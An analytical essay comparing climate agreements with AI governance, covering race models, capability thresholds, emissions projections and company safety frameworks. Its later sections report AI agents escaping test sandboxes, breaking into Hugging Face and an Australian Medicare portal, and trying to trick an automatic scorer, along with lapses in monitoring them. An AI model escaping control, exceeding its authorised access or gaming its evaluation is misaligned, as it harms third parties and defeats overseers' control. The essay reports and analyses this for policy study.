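Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists have neglected the worst outcomes. They noted that warming of at least 3°C gets less attention in IPCC reports than its likelihood warrants. They wanted an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change and research on how warming might combine with war, famine and financial crises.

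Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic Climate Risks Should Be Neither Understated nor Overstated* (2022) that climate researchers already rely too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. This is a fair criticism of many studies, but it answers only part of the argument. Even moderate emissions could cause extreme warming if the climate is unusually sensitive to carbon dioxide. And a study that assumes high emissions may still not examine whether societies would collapse.

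Research of the kind Kemp and colleagues want could help cooperation, depending on what it found. In the 2012 game, the loss would have had to be €95 instead of €15 for an expensive chip to be worth its price across the whole range of possible thresholds, from 100 to 200. Evidence that catastrophe would be several times worse than governments now believe could therefore offset a good deal of uncertainty about where it begins. More precise estimates of the same expected damage would not, though they could still justify preparing for the worst, which doesn't depend on other countries' cooperation.

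### Why AI adds a temptation to go first

A capability threshold for AI is a level of ability at which a system becomes dangerous, for example because it could escape its developers' control or help a novice make a biological weapon. Experts disagree about where these thresholds lie, and Barrett's reasoning implies that this uncertainty alone tempts each developer to make its systems a little more capable. A second temptation is that a government may expect wealth and military supremacy from being the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. Climate change offers no equivalent reward, since no country gains anything by being the first to melt Greenland's ice sheet.

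Researchers disagree about how strong the temptation to race is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing is so dangerous to the racers themselves that they face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too.

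*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes the second view. It values mutual restraint at 5 for each side, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at between 0 and 3, and holding back while the rival races at 0. On these figures, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do the same, and perhaps at a much lower probability. But the paper first valued mutual restraint at 3, and raised it to 5 on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. At 3, mutual restraint would be no better than racing alone. The conclusion therefore depends on a judgement about how well cooperation would work, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

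*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race to superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the severity of the catastrophe varies. Both states pause if they think losing control would be bad enough. Both race if they are nearly level and each fears the other's victory more than losing control. Between these extremes, whether they pause may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the other state tries to overtake it. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the team concedes that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited. They also find that some doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence encourages restraint, because neither state can be sure of winning. This kind of uncertainty may therefore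 help cooperation, although uncertainty about the danger harms it.

Companies may accept larger risks than the public would. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits grow with their AI capabilities. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and once capabilities overtake it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing (slowing down to let safety catch up) is the only one when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable.

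In Fudenberg and Koh's model, joint pacing leaves both firms at least as well off as joint racing when the yearly risk from racing is at least as large as the extra yearly profit growth it brings. If racing adds ten percentage points of growth, both firms prefer to race together until the risk reaches about 10% a year, which amounts to a 63% chance of disaster within a decade. The threshold is this high because the model counts only the firms' own lost profits, not the harm to anyone else. They note that firms would be more willing to slow down if they cared about that harm. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress.

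### What an agreed threshold would have to specify

Barrett joked that governments could solve the climate problem by building a machine certain to cause a catastrophe at a chosen concentration of greenhouse gases. An agreed capability threshold is a milder version of the same idea. Governments that cannot find the true danger line choose one of their own and attach a consequence to crossing it. The Seoul commitments don't do this, because each company picks its own thresholds. A treaty threshold would have to specify

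- which abilities testers measure, with which tools and how much effort;
- when they test, including during training and before a company uses the model internally;
- how far below the suspected danger the line lies;
- what a developer must stop doing when its model reaches the line, and what other members will do if it carries on;
- who may move the line or allow development to resume, and on what evidence.

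The safety margin a treaty needs depends on how fast capabilities grow. Suppose that the relevant ability doubles every four months, the fastest rate the UN panel cites for software tasks, and that testing a model, confirming the result and stopping development also takes four months. The treaty's limit must then be half the dangerous level, or a quarter if the delay is eight months. If experts' estimates of the dangerous level differ by a factor of ten, a cautious treaty has to be based on the lowest, which will seem needlessly strict to anyone who believes the highest.

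Lower, earlier thresholds might help members cooperate. In an experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, giving groups an intermediate target halfway through the game modestly improved their chance of reaching the final one. An early AI threshold that required only notification and joint testing would let governments see whether their rivals comply before much is at stake.

A human-made threshold deters states only if members detect a crossing and respond. They must do so quickly, because a state that breaks the agreement gets a head start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates how confident a state must be of winning the race before cheating looks rational. In one case, the state would need to put its odds of winning at three to one. Faster detection makes such odds harder to reach.

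Thresholds based on computing power, such as the EU's, are easier to check than thresholds based on what a model can do, but an agreement would need a way to lower them as training becomes more efficient. If lowering them takes consensus, a government whose companies are about to exceed the new threshold can block the change.

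## What the climate agreements have changed so far

Governments have had a climate treaty since 1992, but nobody can yet tell whether global emissions have peaked. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, summarised in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), estimates that the world released greenhouse gases with the same warming effect as 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. That is 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, too small a drop to show a peak, because the estimate could be wrong by 5.5 billion tonnes in either direction. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose again, but the total held steady because emissions from land use fell, partly because the wildfire year was milder. Among the six biggest emitters, the United States had by far the largest increase, 133 million tonnes, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered,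 according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

Emissions are growing more slowly. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that they rose by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have risen by 0.8% a year since 2016. If the earlier rate had continued after 2015, emissions in 2025 would have been about 64 billion tonnes, 9% more than the actual total. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

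### How much warming to expect

The table compares two sets of warming projections for 2100. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's projections, and *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives those of Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate policies.

| What governments do | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
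|---|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C (2.2 to 3.4) |
| Meet their climate plans for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C (2.1 to 3.2) |
| Also meet every net-zero target they have announced | 2.1°C | 1.9°C (1.5 to 2.4) |

The two columns give warming estimates with different probabilities. UNEP quotes the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, so its 2.8°C figure leaves a one-in-three chance of more warming. Climate Action Tracker quotes the middle estimate, which warming has a 50% chance of exceeding.

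A projection of this kind takes four steps:

1. Analysts list each country's policies and estimate its emissions in 2030 and 2035.
2. They extend the estimates to 2100, usually by assuming that governments keep making a similar effort.
3. They run the emissions through a simple climate model hundreds of times, varying how strongly the climate responds.
4. They rank the results and publish one of them, such as the middle one, with a range.

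A cruder version needs only one line, because warming is nearly proportional to total carbon dioxide emissions. Starting from today's 1.4°C, if E is future emissions in trillions of tonnes and k is the warming each trillion tonnes causes, then

warming in 2100 ≈ 1.4°C + kE.

The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so another 75 years at that rate would add 3 trillion tonnes. With k at the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45°C, total warming would be 2.75°C. The IPCC's likely range for k, 0.27°C to 0.63°C, gives 2.2°C to 3.3°C. These figures leave out changes in methane and other gases, but they are close to Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies.

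The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least two in three. If the remaining third is split evenly between the two ends of the range, there is about a one-in-six chance of more than 3.3°C of warming even if emissions match the projection's assumptions. GeekWeek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026) cites a similar expert estimate, a 10% risk of more than 3.4°C. Governments can lower E but cannot control k. They could also raise E by repealing the policies that the projection assumes.

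### The overshoot of 1.5°C

The Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit refers to an average over decades, so a single hot year does not breach it. Climate Action Tracker expects that average to cross the limit around 2030. According to the Climate Centre, the World Meteorological Organization estimated in May 2026 that the five-year mean for 2026 to 2030 had a 75% chance of exceeding 1.5°C.

UNEP's 2026 report concludes that governments have lost the chance to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C below 0.1°C. On the lowest path still open, warming has a 66% chance of peaking at no more than 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires emissions to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035, but they would fall by 11% to 15% if every government fully carried out its latest climate plan.

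That path also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century and storing it permanently. Spread over the second half of the century, that would be 6.4 billion tonnes a year. Stephen Smith and colleagues estimated in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024) that the world removes about 2 billion tonnes a year, almost all of it by planting and managing forests, which can burn down. Newer methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, remove only around a million tonnes a year.

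UNEP's emissions gap is the difference, in a given year, between the emissions that governments' plans would produce and the emissions that a chosen temperature path allows. For 2035 the gap is 16 billion tonnes, assuming that poor countries get the support on which some of their targets depend. It would have been 25 billion tonnes if measured against the path UNEP used in 2025. The gap is 9 billion tonnes smaller because UNEP changed the path, rather than because governments acted. Cuts began in 2020 on the old path, whereas on the new one they begin in 2025 and warming overshoots the temperature limit by more. Mail & Guardian notes that the gap between governments' plans and their current policies also shrank, mainly because UNEP dropped the American plan from its calculations after the United States left the Paris Agreement.

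### Compared with the outlook in 2015

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was on course for about 4°C of warming, according to a Reuters report carried by RenewEconomy. Climate Action Tracker's estimates in December 2015 were lower, at 3.6°C under the policies then in force and 2.7°C if governments kept their promises. Its estimates are a better baseline because it also produces today's figures.

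By that measure, projected warming under current policies has fallen by 0.9°C. Governments now have policies about as strong as the promises they made in Paris, which is an achievement. The promises themselves have hardly improved, at least for the years to 2035. Keeping the 2015 promises would have led to 2.7°C of warming, and keeping today's would lead to 2.6°C. Meeting net-zero targets would lower the figure further, but most are due around 2050 or later, long after the ministers who announced them will have left office.

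Most of the improvement also came early. Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has stalled for five years, with reversals in some countries cancelling out advances in others. The latest round of climate plans, for 2035, did not change its projection. Each round is supposed to go further than the last, so this is stronger evidence against the Paris Agreement's five-year cycle than the missed deadlines are.

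Some of the 0.9°C may not be a real reduction. Many researchers in 2015 assumed more coal burning than almost anyone now thinks plausible. Correcting that assumption lowers a projection even if no government has acted. UNEP's figure for current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between its 2024 and 2025 reports, and about a third of that fall came from changes in method. Revisions can also make the outlook worse. Daily Sabah reported that Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, said it was gloomier than the previous one because of the American withdrawal and higher estimates of past emissions.

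### How much credit Paris deserves

UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering warming projections and spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). The claim is most convincing where one can trace the agreement's influence on a national law. Germany wrote the Paris temperature goal into its 2019 climate act. In 2021 its Constitutional Court relied on that goal when it ruled that parliament could not leave so much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030. Parliament then raised the 2030 target from a 55% to a 65% cut in emissions from 1990 levels and moved the climate neutrality date from 2050 to 2045.

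National climate laws seem to reduce emissions. In *Reduction in Greenhouse Gas Emissions from National Climate Legislation* (2020), Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser compared 133 countries from 1999 to 2016 and estimated that these laws had lowered global carbon dioxide emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes. But governments had passed nearly all of the laws before the Paris Agreement took effect, which suggests that many governments didn't need the agreement in order to legislate.

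Defenders of the agreement also say it changed what investors expect. In *Blind to Carbon Risk?* (2020), Irene Monasterolo and Luca de Angelis tested this with share prices. After December 2015, investors treated low-carbon shares as less risky than before, but they reacted only mildly to most carbon-intensive ones. Investors seem to have expected clean energy to grow and doubted that governments would do much to restrict fossil fuels.

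The main rival explanation is that clean technology became cheap. Since 2015 solar power has grown seven times as fast as forecasters expected, GeekWeek reports, but most of the fall in its price came before then. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik found in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (2018) that the cost of solar panels fell by 97% between 1980 and 2012. They attributed about 60% of the decline to policies that created a market for panels, such as German and Japanese subsidies. Chinese manufacturers, with state support, then built factories on an enormous scale, and batteries followed a similar course. The Chinese government had its own reasons for supporting them, including exports, cleaner air and less dependence on imported oil. In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz gave other oil importers that last reason to switch to clean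 technology.

Timing is also a reason not to give the Paris Agreement all the credit. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels hardly grew between 2014 and 2016, before the agreement could have had much effect, and then started rising again.

These causes are hard to separate because each may have helped the others. Germany subsidised solar panels partly to meet its Kyoto target. The subsidies made panels cheaper, which made it easier for governments to promise emissions cuts in Paris. Those promises may have encouraged companies to build more panel factories. Cheap solar power is therefore partly a result of climate diplomacy as well as an alternative explanation for the falling projections.

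Having a climate policy also does not guarantee a measurable result. In *Climate Policies That Achieved Major Emission Reductions* (2024), Annika Stechemesser and colleagues searched for sudden drops in emissions after 1,500 policies in 41 countries. They found 63 large reductions, totalling 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The method misses slow effects, such as those of research funding, but the results suggest that counting new laws is a poor way to measure progress.

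### What studies of Kyoto found

Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, so researchers have no good comparison group for it. The Kyoto Protocol's limits bound only some countries, so researchers can compare those with the rest. One way to do so is the synthetic control method. For each country with a limit, they construct an imaginary twin from a weighted average of countries without one, choosing the weights so that the twin's emissions match the real country's before the protocol. The estimated effect is the difference that opens up afterwards:

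effect = actual emissions − emissions of the twin.

Nada Maamoun used a version of this method in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success* (2019). She estimated that countries with limits emitted about 7% less than they would have without the protocol. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler used synthetic controls in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (2017) and found very little evidence that the protocol had reduced emissions in the major countries with limits. The two results may conflict less than they seem, because an average over many countries can reveal an effect too small to detect in any one of them.

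Governments that expected to cut their emissions anyway may have been the most willing to accept a limit, which would make Kyoto look more effective than it was. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, 2012), which covers 40 countries from 1995 to 2007, addresses this problem by using membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto limits. Governments that like joining treaties tend to join both, but joining the court shouldn't affect a country's emissions directly.

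Aichele and Felbermayr also found that limits reduced a country's own emissions by about 7%. But they found no reduction in its carbon footprint, which counts emissions from making its imports but not its exports. Imported emissions rose by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic ones. Countries with limits had apparently replaced some of their own production with imports. This leakage could distort Maamoun's estimate, because a factory that moves to a country without a limit lowers the real country's emissions and raises the twin's.

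Even without leakage, the effect on the atmosphere would have been small. Countries with Kyoto limits produced roughly a quarter of the world's emissions by the end of the first period, so cutting their emissions by 7% would lower the world total by less than 2%.

### Whether the money arrived

Governments can check whether a promise of money was kept more easily than they can estimate what would have happened without a treaty. The money also affects warming, because some countries' emissions targets are conditional on it. In 2025 UNEP projected up to 2.5°C of warming if governments met only their unconditional targets and up to 2.3°C if they also met the conditional ones.

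In 2009 rich countries promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. According to the OECD, they first did so in 2022. At COP29 in Baku in November 2024, governments agreed on a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead. They also called on everyone to raise total finance from all sources to $1.3 trillion a year by then. If prices rise by 3% a year, $300 billion in 2035 will buy what about $217 billion bought in 2024. Loans count towards the goal, as does private investment that public money attracts. India's negotiator, Chandni Raina, called the agreement "little more than an optical illusion" just after the conference had adopted it. The deadline is still nine years away, but the United States, Germany, Britain and France have all cut their aid budgets since the agreement.

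Adaptation attracts less money than emissions cuts, partly because a sea wall, unlike a solar farm, earns no income to repay a loan. UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* estimated that developing countries will need $310 billion to $365 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. That is 12 to 14 times the $26 billion of public money they received from abroad in 2023, down from $28 billion in 2022. Even if rich countries spent the whole $300 billion on adaptation, it would not meet the estimated need.

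"Loss and damage" is the UN's term for harm that countries have failed to prevent or could not adapt to, such as a destroyed harbour or an island that people must leave. Governments agreed to create a fund for it in 2022. By COP30, in November 2025, they had pledged roughly $800 million and paid in about half. The fund then opened its first call for requests, offering $250 million in grants of $5 million to $20 million, enough for 12 grants of the maximum size. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated that Hurricane Melissa, a few weeks earlier, had caused about $8.8 billion of physical damage in Jamaica, which is about eleven times the total pledged to the fund.

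### The risk that remains

Scientists now expect 0.9°C less warming than they did in 2015. Less warming means fewer extreme heatwaves. The IPCC estimates that a heatwave that used to come once in 50 years would come about 39 times as often at 4°C of warming and 14 times as often at 2°C. The agreements probably account for some of the drop in expected warming, but they are unlikely to account for all of it, and nobody has shown how much is due to them.

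The remaining risk is too high by the Paris Agreement's own goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Even the low end of Climate Action Tracker's range for warming under current policies, 2.2°C, exceeds 2°C. If governments met every target they have announced, including mid-century ones, the middle estimate would be 1.9°C, which is hard to call well below 2°C, and the range would extend to 2.4°C.

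The agreement does not specify how sure governments should be of meeting the goal. UNEP's below-2°C path has a 66% chance of success, which would be intolerable in most other areas of public safety. Under the simple formula above, a 99% chance of staying below 2°C would leave the world about half as much carbon dioxide to emit as an even chance would. This assumes the uncertainty about k follows a bell curve. If very strong warming is more likely than a bell curve implies, the world could emit even less.

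Some countries have already suffered damage that a later fall in temperature could not repair. A UNEP report on overshoot from September 2026 warned that on low-lying islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun", according to Health Policy Watch. It projected that a further 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 would double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific. The sea will keep rising for centuries, even if warming falls back to 1.5°C by 2100.

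## What AI institutions have changed so far

Researchers could estimate Kyoto's effect by comparing countries with and without emission limits. They can't do the same for AI institutions, because these are about three years old and only a handful of companies work at the frontier. The best evidence is the public record of what those companies promised, what they did, and, when they stopped, who made that decision. On that record, the summits have affected the documents companies publish. But every publicly known decision that slowed or restricted a frontier model in 2026 came from a company or a national government.

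### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

The easiest Seoul promise to check is to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Nine months after that deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

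Twelve companies did publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, examines what these documents commit the companies to do. It scores all 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and includes the passages on which the scores are based. Anthropic's framework scored highest overall, at 34%, and that of the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

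| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best of the 12 on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more by adopting commitments that others have already made.

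Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most used phrases like "as appropriate" that left them discretion over major decisions such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a company has broken its promise.

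Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. But when they compared successive versions of the documents, they found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification.

That trend continued in 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies on their safety practices. Anthropic scored highest overall, with a C+. On existential safety, no company scored above a D+, and six failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its grading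 may be strict, but anyone can check the change in Anthropic's commitment against the published text.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

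Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made that promise conditional. Anthropic now says it will delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to companies' frameworks, quotes this wording and finds that Anthropic also removed a commitment on deleting model weights. The company's announcement covered the removal of hard unilateral commitments in general but did not mention this one.

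The new policy also added a roadmap of safety goals and a system of risk reports with provisions for outside review. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. The company said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. In its announcement, quoted by Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

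This is a reasonable argument, since dangerous work may move from a careful developer to a reckless one. But every other developer can make the same argument. Only one company can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every frontier developer adopted Anthropic's condition, at most one would have to pause at any given time. If the leading companies were close together, none would have to pause, and that is probably when they are most tempted to cut corners. Each company would also judge for itself whether it was ahead.

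At Seoul, Anthropic promised to hold back a model that exceeded its risk thresholds, with no exception for a company that might fall behind. The new condition is hard to reconcile with that promise. Anthropic could argue that its thresholds leave room for the condition, but no institution is responsible for judging whether they do.

The company still says the whole industry needs to address these risks together, so its change of policy is also evidence about the institutions. More than two years after Bletchley, they had not made one of the most safety-minded developers confident enough in its rivals' restraint to keep an unconditional promise.

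### Who acted after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The dates below come mainly from Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did |
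|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Received an alert and let the test continue |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face | Detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
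| 21 July | OpenAI | Said so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Published their investigations |
| September | California's attorney general | Announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI |

Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. No AI safety institute or international body is publicly known to have helped detect or stop the attack.

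METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, investigated at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could have refused them access to the agents' transcripts, but gave them about 1,300. It asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings in May and June. Their work still corrected the company's account. OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents had broken in to obtain the answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded from the transcripts that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

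Governments had limited power over the test. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. In Europe, the main model involved had never been on the market, so it was unclear whether the AI Act's reporting duty applied.

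American officials therefore used older powers. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Senator Josh Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said it had been reckless to continue testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

California's lawsuit relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these allegations, and losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that it attacked anyone. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major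 laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, though the court might count many more violations. The state also wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Such an order could affect how OpenAI tests its models, but no court had issued one as of 4 December.

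### How long the Australian government waited to hear

A less damaging incident in Australia shows more clearly what takes up the time. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names but, according to OpenAI, no patient records.

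Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a government address meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, though one might have expected the institute to hear first.

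The whole delay was therefore about 92 days. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it told the government, and nine more inside the government. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovering the breach and giving notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

A duty to report within 15 days of discovery, like California's, would have cut only about 14 of the 92 days. Cutting most of the rest would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents better while they were running, or the government to notice the intruder itself. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an inquiry into why government systems had missed the intruder.

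The breach has also given the Australian government more reason to introduce the AI safety law it plans for 2027. In this case, a developer has so far done more to change an institution than the institution has done to change the developer.

### What slowed development in 2026

Several decisions did slow or restrict frontier AI that year.

| Who decided | Decision | Duration or scope |
|---|---|---|
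| US Commerce Department | Ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic disabled both models for everyone for 18 days |
| OpenAI | Paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment, as it disclosed in July | One internal model |
| OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models, as it announced in August | Two weeks |
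| Anthropic | Paused its riskier training environments and halted outside tests of hacking ability, as it announced in August | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Paused other work in which its most capable models use software tools, in September | Until it was confident of having additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | Shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October |
| International bodies | None publicly known | – |

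The companies made most of these decisions after their own systems had misbehaved. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had also delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns.

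These pauses required sacrifices. OpenAI said the controls it introduced after the July breach came "at the cost of research velocity". The pauses also show that a company in close competition can slow down without an agreement, contrary to what the simplest model of a race predicts. But the companies paused only part of their work, and they chose which part and when to resume.

Public institutions may have influenced the companies indirectly. Several states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence before it published its August report, and a company that expects to defend itself in court has reason to look careful. But no publicly known order required any of the companies' pauses.

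OpenAI's monitoring may have improved after the July breach. On 20 September, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, compared with a week for the Hugging Face attack. But the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

Eight days before that escape, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators already inside OpenAI in May might have questioned the decision to continue the test, whereas METR and Redwood arrived after the damage. The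 other two steps would do more to slow the race, but no company can take them alone.

The US order against Anthropic is the clearest case of a public institution changing a frontier developer's behavior. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut off the models for all customers to make sure it complied.

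The American law firm Greenberg Traurig reports in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that Anthropic understood the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was justified.

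The episode shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market almost immediately, without a new treaty or an AI law. But the order restricted who could use two finished models and did not publicly require Anthropic to stop developing others. It also protected American security by keeping the models from foreigners, including the European officials who wanted to test Mythos. After OpenAI's agents actually broke into another company, the government issued no comparable public order.

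### What the summits can take credit for

Defenders of the summits and safety institutes credit them with spreading safety frameworks, arranging tests of new models, and giving governments and companies a common language for the risks. They don't usually claim that these institutions have stopped a dangerous model. This work could matter a great deal later, even if it has prevented little so far.

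The claim about frameworks is the easiest to test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the commitments drew on them, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains in its account of British AI policy. But the number of companies with a framework rose from three to 12. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before Seoul, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just before the Paris deadline. The timing suggests that the summits at least made companies publish sooner.

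It is harder to show that the promises changed how companies behave. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on a separate set of promises they had made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored highest, all with at least 66%. Companies that had signed earlier also scored higher. But as with Kyoto's limits, the most careful companies may simply have signed first.

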